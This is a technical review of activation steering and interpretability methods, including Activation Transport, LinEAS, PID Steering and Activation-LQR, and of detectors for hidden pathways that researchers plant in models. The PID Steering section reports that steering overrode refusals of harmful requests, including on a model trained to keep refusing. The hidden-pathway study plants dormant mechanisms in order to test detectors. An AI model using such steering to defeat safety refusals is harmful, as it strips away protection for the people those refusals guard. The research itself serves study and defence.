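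The example is less clear-cut than Grant and colleagues suggest. Adding the same vector to the second B state changes the answer through unit 1, which a natural A state also uses. As a check, they project the edited states onto the region spanned by the A states, and the answer no longer changes. But both edited states project to the midpoint of the two A states, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which the network does not classify as A. This check would therefore reject a genuine success along with a spurious one.

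A hidden pathway can also remain dormant until the context changes. In an extended version of the network, unit 3 and a signal from the context both contribute to a third answer, C. For an unedited B state, C wins only if the signal is above 1.25. After the edit to the first B state, a signal above 0.75 is enough. Tests using only contexts with weaker signals would not reveal the change.

To reduce divergence, Grant and colleagues add a penalty when training DAS:

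½‖x − h*‖² − ½ cos(x, h*)

x is the edited state, and h* is the average of natural states that have the variable values the edit should produce. On a Llama-based model, a small weight on this penalty reduced the earth mover's distance without lowering accuracy. On a synthetic task, a version of the penalty restricted to the relevant dimensions cut the distance from 0.032 to 0.007 and transferred better to held-out classes.

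The penalty requires the researcher to know which natural states have the right values. It also reduces both harmless and pernicious divergence, and Grant and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller distance does not rule out a hidden pathway. The average h* might not itself be a natural state, as the midpoint in their example shows.

### Testing detectors on planted pathways

In an ordinary model, nobody knows which successful interventions worked for the wrong reason. Liu and Chen (2026) addressed this in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* by adding hidden pathways to GPT-2 small, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so they didn't affect normal behaviour. If an intervention produced the expected answer with the pathways enabled but not with them disabled, Liu and Chen counted it as a wrong-mechanism success.

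The researchers planted four kinds of pathway. The first used new units, the second added extra input to one existing neuron, and the third added extra input to 64 existing neurons. These three pushed individual neurons outside their natural ranges. The fourth spread its input over 128 neurons and kept each within its range, so only the combination of values was unusual.

Their own detector, Hidden-Pathway Contribution, reruns the intervention but clamps each later MLP neuron to the range it has in natural runs with the same answer. The score is how much clamping reduces the logit difference, as a fraction of a typical logit difference. A second version first projects each layer's MLP activations towards similar natural ones. The table shows how well several detectors separated successes that used the wrong mechanism from genuine ones on two tasks, subject–verb agreement and choosing "he"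 or "she". In the table, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the ranges cover all models and both tasks.

| Detector | Neurons pushed out of range | All neurons within range |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest natural state | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.28–0.82 | 0.30–0.68 |
| Clamping | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Projection, then clamping | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

Distance at the edited layer was often worse than chance at telling genuine successes from false ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway can let a small, natural-looking shift change the answer, while genuine successes often need larger shifts. This casts doubt on the rule in *reward-lens* that labels a divergent patch pernicious whenever it has a substantial effect, because genuine successes also have substantial effects.

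The clamping scores are high partly by construction, because three of the four kinds of pathway have exactly the property that clamping tests for. The within-range pathways are a fairer test, and their results depend heavily on the model and task. Clamping covers only MLP neurons at the final token, so it can't detect pathways through attention or at other positions. Self-repair in later layers can also change how much of the answer appears to depend on the clamped neurons.

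Training an intervention can make the problem worse. On the pronoun task, when DAS was trained with planted pathways that pushed neurons out of range, 81% to 100% of its successes came mainly through those pathways. In a set of runs on GPT-2, penalising unnatural activity in later layers cut this share from nearly 100% to under 5%, while the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%.

In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied heavily on out-of-range neurons, except when Liu and Chen barred DAS in Qwen2.5-7B from the main directions that carry the answer. In two of the three versions they tested, about 30% of DAS's successes on subject–verb agreement relied on such neurons. These successes are good candidates for wrong-mechanism successes, but there is no way to confirm them without planted pathways. The low rate elsewhere is reassuring only about out-of-range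 neurons, because the same test caught at most 2.6% of the wrong-mechanism successes that used within-range pathways.

### Predicting side effects before steering

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, tried to predict how steering one behaviour would change others. They first measured these side effects among 67 behaviours in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B, steering at one layer and scoring the text with another language model. In between 33% and 50% of the pairs they tested, steering one behaviour had a significant effect on the other, with a median size of 0.20 to 0.25 on a four-point scale.

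The effects of steering one behavior on another were often asymmetric. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18% to 26% had opposite signs. The cosine similarity between two steering vectors cannot predict this asymmetry, because it is the same in both directions.

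Their forecast uses only unsteered text. They fit a matrix W that predicts the state four or five layers after the steering layer from the state at the steering layer. They also train a linear probe r_j to recognise each behaviour j at the later layer. The predicted effect of steering vector v_i on behaviour j is

M̂(i,j) = (W v_i)·r_j

W plays the same role as the Jacobian product, but it comes from correlations in ordinary text, so it may also reflect features that merely occur together.

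For behaviours left out of the fitting, the rank correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.27 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for cosine similarity. Repeated measurements of the effects agreed at 0.79 to 0.91, so the forecast leaves much of the pattern unexplained. Among the 10% of effects it predicted to be largest, the forecast got the sign right for 68% to 78%, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. It was worse at predicting size. A behaviour's average response to other steering vectors identified the largest effects more accurately, but computing that average requires steering the model first.

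Replacing W v_i with the actual shift from a steered run raised the correlation only slightly, to between 0.27 and 0.45. The main weakness is therefore in the probes, and even an exact record of the drift at that layer would not predict behaviour well. These correlations cover only the 37 to 46 behaviours that the probes could recognise reliably. Human raters reproduced the scoring model's ordering on only 4 of the 15 behaviours they checked.

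*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) also found that side effects can be partly predicted, here from statistics of individual features. The evidence was strong in GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M and Llama-3.1-8B but weaker in Gemma-2-2B. Adding up the predictions for each layer could give a forecast for several steered layers, but it would miss any interaction between the edits.

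### What to log at each layer

These results support a procedure that records the drift and its effect on the output separately:

1. Run the edited and unedited models on the same fixed text. At each layer, save d(l) and D(l), and compute the reaction as D(l+1) − D(l) − d(l). This shows whether the drift grows because of new edits or because later layers amplify earlier ones.
2. Record the relative length and angle of the drift, with and without the first token and the dominant component. For steering, also record its projection on that layer's mean-difference vector and the length of the remainder. Compare each value with the spread between natural states.
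3. Add the edits one at a time, from the first layer to the last, and compute the output KL at every token position after each addition. A sudden rise shows which addition causes trouble, given the edits already in place.
4. Let the edited model write freely. Check the perplexity ratio in both directions, repetition and length, and have a person or another model judge coherence.
5. If the aim is to explain a mechanism, clamp later neurons to their natural ranges and see whether the result survives.

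Step 3 needs one run per added edit on each text, which takes little compute even for 32 layers. The order of the edits matters, though, because an edit that seems harmless when added second might cause a collapse if added first.

The procedure cannot reliably detect a hidden pathway that keeps every neuron within its natural range, or a dormant change that none of the test prompts trigger. None of these studies tested the distance measures or the clamping test on edits at many layers at once. With such edits, attention could carry the effects of an earlier edit to other tokens before a later edit cancels the drift at the layers where a researcher measures it. Logging every token position would reveal the drift at those tokens, but not whether the model will use it later in a longer text.

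## Computing later edits with earlier ones in place

A steering vector computed from unsteered runs may correct for a difference in activations that edits at earlier layers have already removed. Sequential estimation avoids this by recording each layer's activations with all the earlier edits applied. The measured benefit so far is small, partly because of how the best-known method treats its target texts.

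### Fitting one layer at a time

Activation Transport, a method from researchers at Apple, edits each coordinate of an activation vector separately. In *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2025) start with two sets of texts, such as toxic sentences (the source) and harmless ones (the target). They average each coordinate over the tokens of a text to get one number per coordinate for each text. For each coordinate, they look for a function T that transforms the source numbers so that they have the same distribution as the target numbers.

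The simplest choice is a mean shift,

T(a) = a + m_b − m_a

where m_a and m_b are the source and target averages. Over all coordinates, this is the usual mean-difference vector. The affine form, T(a) = ωa + β, can also stretch or compress the distribution. To fit it, the researchers sort both sets of numbers, pair the lowest with the lowest and so on up to the highest, and use least squares:

ω = Σ (a(i) − m_a)(b(i) − m_b) / Σ (a(i) − m_a)²

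β = m_b − ωm_a

For example, if the source values are 0, 2 and 4 and the target values are 5, 6 and 7, then ω = 0.5 and β = 5, and the map matches all three targets. A mean shift would give 4, 6 and 8, which have the right average but twice the spread of the targets.

A strength λ between 0 and 1 controls the mix of old and new values, (1 − λ)a + λT(a). When used to remove a behaviour, the method does not change values outside the range of the source texts, where the map is least reliable.

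The procedure for several layers is:

1. Run both sets of texts up to the first layer to edit, and fit a map for each coordinate.
2. Apply these maps to the activations and run the model on to the next layer.
3. Fit that layer's maps to the new activations, then apply them too.
4. Continue until every chosen layer has its maps.

Rodríguez and colleagues count two passes through each layer, one to fit the maps and one to apply them, so the procedure takes about twice as much compute as collecting all the activations at once, however many layers there are. Once λ is fixed, a user can fold each map into the weights of the linear layer before it, so the edits add no computation when the model runs.

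The same sequential fitting works with other kinds of map. *Iterative Matrix Steering*, a LessWrong post, uses a full matrix at each layer instead of one factor per coordinate, and attributes the text's coherence to the layer-by-layer fitting.

### Whether the target moves too

In the formal definition of Activation Transport, the target texts also pass through the earlier maps. This can cause the K-fold overshoot that sequential fitting is meant to prevent. Suppose the stream is a single number that layers pass on unchanged, with an average of 0 on source texts and 1 on target texts. The first edit adds 1 and brings the source average to 1. But if the target texts receive the same edit, their average moves to 2 and the gap is still 1. Each later edit then adds another 1, so K edits move the source average to K instead of 1. If the target activations come from unedited runs instead, the target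 average stays at 1 and every later edit is zero.

The same is true of any linear model, because adding one vector to both sets cannot change the difference between their averages. Mean shifts fitted with earlier edits in place are then identical to those fitted on unsteered runs. In a real model, they differ only because of nonlinear reactions and the limit on the range of values. An affine map, by contrast, multiplies the difference by ω, which narrows it if ω is between 0 and 1 and widens it if ω is above 1.

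### Sequential and simultaneous fitting compared

Rodríguez and colleagues compared sequential fitting with simultaneous fitting, which computes every map from unsteered runs. They gave the models 1,000 prompts that tend to elicit toxic text and had another language model judge the continuations. The table shows the percentage judged toxic and the edited model's perplexity on Wikipedia sentences. Without edits, Gemma2-2B had a toxicity of 13.25% and a perplexity of 13.98, and Llama3-8B had a toxicity of 15.00% and a perplexity of 9.06. They applied all the maps at full strength (λ = 1) except the simultaneous affine maps on Gemma's normalised block outputs, which they applied at λ = 0.9.

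| Model and edited activations | Map | Toxicity, simultaneous | Toxicity, sequential | Perplexity, simultaneous | Perplexity, sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B, attention outputs | Mean shift | 5.60 ± 1.01 | 5.14 ± 0.50 | 13.90 | 14.08 |
| Gemma2-2B, attention outputs | Affine | 5.75 ± 0.90 | 5.06 ± 0.63 | 14.04 | 14.21 |
| Gemma2-2B, normalised block outputs | Mean shift | 4.47 ± 0.65 | 4.10 ± 0.41 | 14.11 | 14.21 |
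| Gemma2-2B, normalised block outputs | Affine | 4.40 ± 0.39 | 4.14 ± 0.55 | 14.54 | 14.79 |
| Llama3-8B, attention outputs | Mean shift | 6.73 ± 1.13 | 5.60 ± 0.34 | 9.35 | 9.56 |
| Llama3-8B, attention outputs | Affine | 6.55 ± 0.75 | 6.68 ± 0.81 | 9.38 | 9.56 |

Sequential fitting gave lower toxicity in five of the six rows, but the error ranges overlap in all of them. Toxicity measured by a separate classifier was lower in all six, by at most 0.09 percentage points. Perplexity was also slightly higher in every row, so the sequential maps may just edit the activations somewhat more strongly. Adjusting λ until the perplexities matched would test this. The gain is modest at best, as one would expect if the activations for the target texts shift along with those for the source texts.

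Sequential fitting also does not guarantee that editing more layers helps. *Beyond Steering Vector* (Jin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) lists results for Activation Transport on AxBench, a benchmark that scores steered text from 0 to 2 for including a concept, following the instruction and staying fluent. Editing all layers scored higher than editing only layer 20 in Gemma-2-2B (0.187 versus 0.144) but lower in Gemma-2-9B (0.161 versus 0.270). Asking for the concept in the prompt scored much higher than either method in both models, with 0.731 in Gemma-2-2B and 1.075 in Gemma-2-9B.

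### Steering with differences between layers

The simultaneous maps in the table edited many layers at or near full strength without the collapse that full-strength steering caused in Llama. This is probably because the maps edited what individual blocks add to the stream, while the steering vectors in Llama represented the gap in the whole stream.

To see why this matters, let g(l) again be the mean-difference vector for the stream entering layer l. A researcher could add g(1) at the start and then, after each layer l, only the difference g(l+1) − g(l). If the layers pass the added shifts on unchanged, the sum telescopes, meaning that everything cancels except the last term:

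g(1) + [g(2) − g(1)] + ... + [g(L) − g(L−1)] = g(L)

The final drift then equals the natural gap, regardless of the number of layers. Each difference g(l+1) − g(l) is the average gap in what layer l adds to the stream, so shifting every attention and MLP output by its own mean difference is nearly the same edit.

The cancellation is only approximate when layers react to the shift. Write the natural gap as

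g(l+1) = J(l) g(l) + n(l)

where J(l) = I + A(l) is the layer's Jacobian and n(l) is the part of the gap that comes from elsewhere, such as earlier tokens. If earlier edits have already produced the shift g(l), the layer turns it into J(l) g(l) without help, and the only edit still needed is n(l). The layer difference is n(l) + A(l) g(l), so it adds the layer's reaction a second time. Suppose each of ten layers multiplies a gap of 1 by 1.1, giving a natural final gap of 2.59. Steering with layer differences produces a shift of 4.95, which is 1.9 times too large, while adding the full vector at all eleven points overshoots elevenfold. Sequential fitting with unedited targets would recover n(l) itself, at the cost of the extra passes.

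In *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation*, Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues (2025) report a comparison that fits this explanation. They computed ordinary mean-difference vectors from 32 toxic and 32 harmless sentences and added them to the stream at every layer. In DeepSeek-7B, perplexity on Wikipedia rose from 8.49 to over 1,000. In Gemma2-2B, it rose from 14.79 to 23.52, and accuracy on MMLU fell from 53.0% to 26.9%, close to guessing. When they applied Activation Transport to attention outputs, Gemma2-2B had a perplexity of 14.78 and an MMLU accuracy of 52.4%.

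The two methods edit in different places, but Activation Transport also used affine maps and sequential fitting. The simultaneous mean shifts in the earlier table used neither and still barely changed Gemma's perplexity, so where the edit is made seems to matter more than the order of fitting. Another result counts against a large overshoot. When Rodríguez and colleagues steered Gemma2-2B towards seven concepts by editing normalised block outputs, mean shifts worked best at a strength of about 2.5. If these shifts had overshot at full strength, the best value should have been below 1. Affine maps worked best at about 1, where a typical concept appeared in 87% of the texts.

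### Fitting all layers together

Sequential fitting fixes each layer's maps without accounting for their effects on later layers. LinEAS, the main method in *End-to-end Learning*, instead trains the affine maps for all layers together by gradient descent. For each coordinate at each layer, it computes the squared Wasserstein distance between the values on the edited source texts and those on the target texts, by sorting both sets of values and averaging the squared differences between them. The training loss is the sum of these distances over all coordinates and layers. The target activations come from the unedited model, so they stay fixed during training.

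Joint training can leave a small mismatch at one layer to avoid a larger one later. Suppose the gap without edits is 1 at each of two successive layers, but the second layer doubles any shift that an edit adds. Sequential fitting with a fixed target adds 1 at the first layer, which becomes a shift of 2 at the second, so it subtracts 1 there. A single edit of 0.6 at the first layer would leave a squared error of 0.16 there and 0.04 at the second. Joint training can produce this solution if its loss penalizes the number or size of the edits.

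If there were no penalty and the maps were flexible enough to match every distribution exactly, sequential fitting would already bring this loss to zero, so any advantage of joint training comes from the limits on the maps. LinEAS can add a penalty that sets many of the edits to exactly zero. In Qwen-7B, editing about 1% of the activations reduced toxicity about as much as editing all of them, and did less harm to perplexity and MMLU accuracy.

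The main experiments used no such penalty. The next table shows the percentage of toxic responses to 2,546 prompts from a demanding toxicity test, with maps fitted to 32 or 1,024 sentences per set.

| Model | Unsteered | Activation Transport, 32 | LinEAS, 32 | Activation Transport, 1,024 | LinEAS, 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 13.4 | 7.8 | 4.0 | 6.1 | 3.5 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 23.1 | 13.9 | 12.7 | 11.6 | 12.6 |
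| Qwen-7B | 25.2 | 16.0 | 15.4 | 13.6 | 13.9 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 18.6 | 11.1 | 12.1 | 9.4 | 9.5 |

With 32 sentences, LinEAS did better in three of the four models, though only slightly in the two Qwen models. With 1,024 sentences, it did better only in Gemma. These figures don't support Rodríguez and colleagues' description of LinEAS as well ahead of all other methods in this setting too. LinEAS also takes longer to fit, needing 564 seconds with 32 sentences, compared with 16 for Activation Transport.

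LinEAS's clearer advantage is that it is less sensitive to a poor choice of layers. The table uses the best overall choice for each method, which was attention outputs for Activation Transport and normalisation layers for LinEAS. When both edited normalisation layers, Activation Transport raised DeepSeek's toxicity from 18.6% to 24.3%, while LinEAS lowered it to 12.1%. In Gemma, editing those layers gave a toxicity of 7.3% with Activation Transport and 4.0% with LinEAS, so LinEAS's lead in that model doesn't come from editing different layers.

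These comparisons don't isolate the effect of joint training, because the two methods also use different targets. Activation Transport passes its target texts through the edits, and LinEAS does not. Testing a sequential method with unedited targets would show how much of the improvement comes from the unedited targets alone.

The LinEAS loss also covers only the source texts, so it doesn't penalize changes to text that was already harmless. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) trains the maps together with a small classifier that sets the strength of the edit for each activation. Under the original loss, the classifier learned a strength near 1 for every activation, so the method adds a penalty for changing activations that should stay as they are.

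### Steering several traits

Even jointly trained maps can interfere with each other when they serve different purposes. Rodríguez and colleagues trained separate maps for five concepts, including "elephant" and "fishing", and applied them in pairs. Both concepts appeared in only 1.3% of texts with Activation Transport, 19% with the best version of LinEAS, and 17% when the prompt asked for both. No concept's maps had been trained on activations that another concept's maps had already changed.

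Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* with a method called Sequential Adaptive Steering. They wanted users to be able to set five personality traits, including extraversion and agreeableness, independently. Each trait gets one steering vector, at the layer where activations from high-trait and low-trait texts are easiest to separate. They train a linear probe at that layer to tell the two apart and use its weights, scaled to length 1, as the steering vector.

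For each later trait, they train the probe on a mixture of unsteered activations and activations already steered by the earlier vectors, with the strength of the earlier steering chosen at random. Because this random shift carries no information about the new trait, the probe predicts the trait best when it doesn't rely on the shift.

A simplified case shows how this changes the vector. Let δ be the difference between the average high-trait and low-trait activations, and s the shift that reaches this layer per unit of earlier steering. Let σ² be the variance of the earlier strength across the training data. If all other variation has variance 1 in every direction, the best linear separator points along

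w = δ − [σ²(s·δ) / (1 + σ²‖s‖²)] s

The new vector w then overlaps with the earlier shift s by w·s = (s·δ)/(1 + σ²‖s‖²). With ‖s‖ = 1 and σ = 2, the overlap is a fifth of what it would be without the random steering, so the new vector does less to strengthen or cancel the earlier edit.

Hoppe and colleagues report that the five vectors also become closer to perpendicular to one another, but low similarity between vectors at different layers is weak evidence that they no longer interfere. According to the derivation, a later vector should avoid the direction of s, the earlier shift as it arrives at the later layer. Layers change the direction of shifts, so s may point in a very different direction from the original steering vector.

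### How well Sequential Adaptive Steering works

The main test tried to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct more extraverted, more neurotic and less agreeable all at once. GPT-4 scored its answers to a personality questionnaire from 1 to 5. The paper's main figure leaves out the naive method, which trains every probe on unsteered activations, on the grounds that its text collapses before the traits change much. Another experiment does include it:

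| Method | Perplexity | Extraversion (aim: higher) | Neuroticism (aim: higher) | Agreeableness (aim: lower) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 9.95 | 3.50 | 2.88 | 4.00 |
| Sequential Adaptive Steering | 14.54 | 4.20 | 4.10 | 2.62 |
| Naive | 27.16 | 3.62 | 3.10 | 3.61 |
| Sequential, at random layers | 14.79 | 3.30 | 2.92 | 3.83 |

The sequential method moved all three traits several times as far as the naive method did, and it raised perplexity much less. It barely moved them when applied at random layers, so its effect depends as much on choosing suitable layers as on training the probes in sequence.

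The naive method probably ran at too high a strength for a fair comparison at this single setting. Hoppe and colleagues set a 50% limit on the rise in perplexity when they choose the strength for each trait, but the naive method raised it by 173%, compared with 46% for their sequential method. Their plot of trait scores against perplexity over a range of strengths is better evidence because it compares the methods at equal perplexity. The sequential method had higher trait scores throughout that plot too. However, they capped responses at 20 new tokens, which is too short to show whether the text would break down later.

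### What each method assumes about later use

The methods differ in how freely someone can change the edits after fitting them.

| Method | Activations used for fitting | What has to stay the same in use |
|---|---|---|
| Activation Transport | Runs with all earlier maps at full strength | The earlier maps and their strength |
| LinEAS | Runs with all maps active | The whole set of maps |
| Layer differences | Unsteered runs | All earlier edits, at one common strength |
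| Sequential Adaptive Steering | Unsteered runs and runs with random earlier strengths | The layers, and strengths within the sampled range |

In Activation Transport, removing an early map changes the inputs to all the later ones, but removing the last map leaves the others as they were during fitting. Removing the last map is not as safe in LinEAS, which trains its maps together. An early map may close only part of its layer's gap and leave the rest to a later map, much as transcoders trained together learn to offset each other's errors. Lowering λ causes a similar problem for both methods, because each map then receives activations partway between those of the unsteered run and those used for fitting.

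Layer differences require no refitting, but if a layer is left out, the differences between adjacent layers no longer form a telescoping sum. If the last edit came before layer j and the next comes before layer l, the next edit should use g(l) − g(j). Layer differences also work only if the layers respond little to the shifts, which a researcher can check by measuring the drift.

Activation Transport and LinEAS let users adjust one overall strength, λ, but only Sequential Adaptive Steering trains its vectors so that users can set the strength of each one separately. Each vector therefore has to work reasonably well with many combinations of earlier steering, and may not be the best for any of them. Hoppe and colleagues also found that the safe strength for each trait falls as more traits become active.

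All four methods compute their maps or vectors before the model sees the user's prompt. Nguyen and colleagues interpret sequential steering as proportional control, in which each edit responds to the gap that remains at its layer. But these methods measure that gap as an average over the fitting texts, and earlier edits may leave a different gap on a new prompt.

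## Correcting the error layer by layer with feedback

A thermostat measures the temperature of a room and turns up the heating if the room is too cold. This is feedback control, in which each correction depends on a measurement of how far the system is from where it should be. The current temperature is the state, the desired temperature is the target, and the error is the target minus the state. The gain is the size of the correction per unit of error.

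Suppose the heater's output is proportional to the error, and the room keeps losing heat through its walls. At the target temperature the error is zero, so the heater would switch off and the room would cool. The temperature therefore settles a little below the target, where the heater replaces the lost heat, leaving a gap called the steady-state error. A higher gain shrinks this error but can also make the temperature overshoot the target and swing back and forth around it.

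### Layers as time steps

Nguyen and colleagues applied this idea to language models in a method called PID Steering, which treats each layer as one step in time. They use pairs of prompts, one that shows the desired behaviour and one that doesn't, and steer only the prompts without it. The state is the average activation on the steered prompts, the target is the average on the desired prompts at the same layer, and e(l) is the error. Let c(l) be the correction that they add to the state entering layer l, and J(l) the layer's Jacobian averaged over the desired prompts. Then

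e(l+1) ≈ J(l) [e(l) − c(l)] + w(l)

The disturbance w(l) is new error that arises within the layer, partly from nonlinearity and partly from differences between prompts. For example, if the layer amplifies errors most on the pairs where they are already large, the average error grows more than the average Jacobian predicts.

A proportional controller sets c(l) = K_p e(l), where K_p is the gain. If J and w are constant numbers and the loop is stable, the error settles at

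w / (1 − J(1 − K_p))

which is zero only if there is no disturbance. Nguyen and colleagues argue that ordinary mean-difference steering, directional ablation and the mean-shift version of Activation Transport are all proportional controllers, and so all leave a steady-state error. The analogy is loose for mean-difference steering, whose vectors don't respond to earlier edits.

PID stands for proportional, integral and derivative. The full rule is

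c(l) = K_p e(l) + K_i [e(1) + ... + e(l−1)] + K_d [e(l) − e(l−1)]

The integral term adds up past errors, so it keeps growing while the error stays positive. The derivative term depends on how fast the error is changing and weakens the correction when the error is already falling.

As an example, let J = 1 and w = 1, with an initial error of 10 and gains of K_p = 0.5, K_i = 0.1 and K_d = 0.2. The error before layer 1 counts as zero. With all three terms, the first correction is 0.5 × 10 + 0.2 × 10 = 7, which leaves an error of 10 − 7 + 1 = 4. The second correction is 0.5 × 4 + 0.1 × 10 − 0.2 × 6 = 1.8, which leaves an error of 3.2. The table shows the error entering each layer.

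| Terms used | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 10 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Proportional and integral | 10 | 6 | 3 | 0.9 | −0.5 | −1.2 | −1.6 | −1.6 | −1.5 |
| All three | 10 | 4 | 3.2 | 1.4 | 0.3 | −0.5 | −1.0 | −1.2 | −1.3 |

With proportional control alone, the error settles at 2. Adding the integral term makes the error overshoot to −1.6 before it eventually returns to zero. At that point, the past errors sum to 10, so the integral correction is 0.1 × 10 = 1, which cancels the disturbance. Adding the derivative term reduces the overshoot to 1.3.

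That improvement depends on the large first correction. If the derivative term starts one layer later, the overshoot is 1.7, worse than with no derivative term. Nguyen and colleagues give a proof that the derivative term never increases the first overshoot. But the proof assumes that the error and the accumulated sum just before the peak are the same with and without the derivative term, although the term would already have changed them.

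The steady-state error also matters less than it seems, because the table gives the error just before each correction, while the layer processes the state just after it. In the example, proportional control eventually leaves the corrected state 1 short of the target, and adding the integral term leaves it 1 beyond. With K_p = 1, proportional control alone would put the corrected state exactly on target at every layer. The error before correction matters mainly at the end of the network, where no further correction follows.

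### What PID Steering achieved

Nguyen and colleagues tested the theory on a randomly initialised Llama 3 network with 150 layers and on the trained model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They plotted the inner product of each layer's average error with the initial error. Under proportional control, this product levelled off above zero. Adding the integral term brought it close to zero after a large overshoot, and adding the derivative term made the overshoot much smaller. These results match the theory's predictions. However, the inner product does not measure error that has turned away from its initial direction, and shifts in trained models usually turn away within a few layers.

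The toxicity experiment closely followed the earlier tests of Activation Transport, with the same two models and a language model as the judge.

| Model | Method | Toxic continuations | Perplexity on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | Unsteered | 13.42% | 13.98 |
| Gemma2-2B | Mean shifts, simultaneous | 5.20% | 14.53 |
| Gemma2-2B | Mean shifts, sequential | 3.23% | 14.92 |
| Gemma2-2B | PID Steering | 2.90% | 15.22 |
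| Llama3-8B | Unsteered | 15.00% | 9.06 |
| Llama3-8B | Mean shifts, simultaneous | 6.56% | 9.36 |
| Llama3-8B | Mean shifts, sequential | 5.09% | 9.83 |
| Llama3-8B | PID Steering | 4.36% | 9.56 |

Sequential fitting accounts for more of the improvement than the integral and derivative terms do. Its benefit is also larger than the one Rodríguez and colleagues found for mean shifts, perhaps because Nguyen and colleagues' equations leave the target texts unedited. The error ranges of PID Steering and sequential mean shifts overlap in both models. The integral term increases the dose, so a fair test would compare PID Steering with mean shifts at a higher strength.

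PID Steering also overrode refusals of harmful requests more often than mean-difference vectors did in all eight models tested. In seven models the gain was between 0.3 and 5.8 percentage points on a test set of about 104 prompts, so one point is roughly one prompt. In the eighth, a version of Gemma2-9B with extra training to keep refusing, the success rate was 34.8% with PID Steering and 11.9% with mean-difference vectors.

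The researchers steered FLUX.1 schnell towards "cyberpunk" and "steampunk" image styles, using 2,048 captions to compute the vectors and 512 to test them. At strengths between 0.4 and 0.8, PID Steering produced the style more often than mean shifts did, but its pictures matched their captions slightly less well.

### When the theory applies

The stability theorem says that the average error stays bounded if several conditions hold. The disturbance has to be bounded, and no layer's average Jacobian may stretch a vector by more than some factor M. Each gain is a single number that applies to every layer and direction. K_p must lie within 1/M of 1, the integral gain must satisfy

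M|1 − K_p| + M K_i < 1

and K_d must be small enough. Even then, the integral term can cancel only disturbances that a change to the layer's input could have produced. It cancels them completely only if the Jacobian and the disturbance settle to constant values with depth, which is unlikely in a trained model.

The proof of the integral condition also contains a sign error. It replaces each quantity with its length, which removes the minus sign that makes the integral term a correction. With q = M|1 − K_p|, the resulting equation should be

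λ² − (q + 1)λ + (q − M K_i) = 0

but the paper has q + M K_i in the last bracket. The correct equation has a root above 1 for every positive K_i, so the argument gives no bound. The condition does guarantee stability when J is one constant number, as in the worked example, but the proof does not extend it to matrices that change from layer to layer.

In practice, the condition poorly predicts which gains work. At K_p = 1, it limits K_i to 0.23 in Gemma-2-9B and about 0.14 in Gemma-2-2B, which implies values of M around 4 and 7, respectively. K_p = 0 is therefore far outside the permitted range, but Nguyen and colleagues also tried it in Gemma-2-2B, and raising K_i still reduced toxicity.

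### Corrections computed before the prompt

PID Steering uses feedback only while researchers compute its vectors. They measure the average errors on training prompts, turn them into one vector per layer, and add the same vectors on every later prompt. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (Skifstad, Yang and Chou, 2026) describes the method as effectively open-loop, the engineering term for control that runs without feedback.

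The correction can be much too large or too small for an individual prompt. Suppose the vectors remove an average error of 10. A prompt with an error of 14 still has an error of 4, and a prompt with no error overshoots by 10. Later layers can shrink or amplify these differences, but no later correction adjusts for them. Directional ablation is closer to real feedback because the size of its edit depends on the current state.

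### Activation-LQR

Skifstad and colleagues' own method, Activation-LQR, takes a measurement at every layer as the model runs. LQR stands for linear quadratic regulator, a standard way to choose corrections by balancing their size against the remaining error.

Let v(l) be the mean-difference vector at layer l, scaled to length 1, and μ(l) its original length. The target for the state's component along v(l) is λμ(l), where the user chooses the strength λ. The method reads the last token's state x(l) and computes the shortfall,

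a(l) = λμ(l) − v(l)·x(l)

and then adds the edit

d(l) = a(l) K(l) v(l)

after the layer. The gain K(l) is a matrix that the researchers compute in advance. They linearise each layer around the average activations on the desired prompts and use the resulting Jacobians for every run. Writing δ(l) for the deviation from the target state, they minimise

Σ [δ(l)ᵀ Q δ(l) + d(l)ᵀ R d(l)], where δ(l+1) = J(l) δ(l) + d(l)

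A larger Q puts more weight on reaching the target, and a larger R on keeping edits small. The calculation starts at the last layer and works backwards, so each gain accounts for how later layers will change any remaining error.

If the state is a single number and Q = R = 1, the best edit far from the last layer removes a larger share of the error as J grows. When J = 0.5, so that errors shrink even without edits, it removes 53% of the error that would otherwise reach the next layer. It removes 62% when J = 1 and 81% when J = 2. The method therefore corrects more strongly where the network would amplify the error, unlike a proportional controller with one fixed gain.

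K(l) and v(l) are the same for every prompt, so their product is too. Activation-LQR is therefore ordinary steering along a precomputed vector, with a strength that depends on the shortfall. It also loses some of LQR's optimality, because LQR assumes access to the whole deviation and Activation-LQR measures only one component of it.

### Evidence for local linearity

Reusing one set of Jacobians makes sense only if Jacobians are similar across prompts. For each layer of Gemma-2-2B, Skifstad and colleagues computed the Jacobians at 50 activations and compared the few output directions that each Jacobian stretches most. On a scale from 0 to 1, similarity for unrelated prompts reached about 0.8 in early and late layers and was lower in the middle layers. For prompts about the same concept, similarity in the middle layers was around 0.5. Qwen and Llama models showed similar patterns.

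These scores show that a layer's strongest responses tend to point in similar directions. But the scores don't measure input directions, so we can't tell from them whether the same change of input causes those responses on each prompt.

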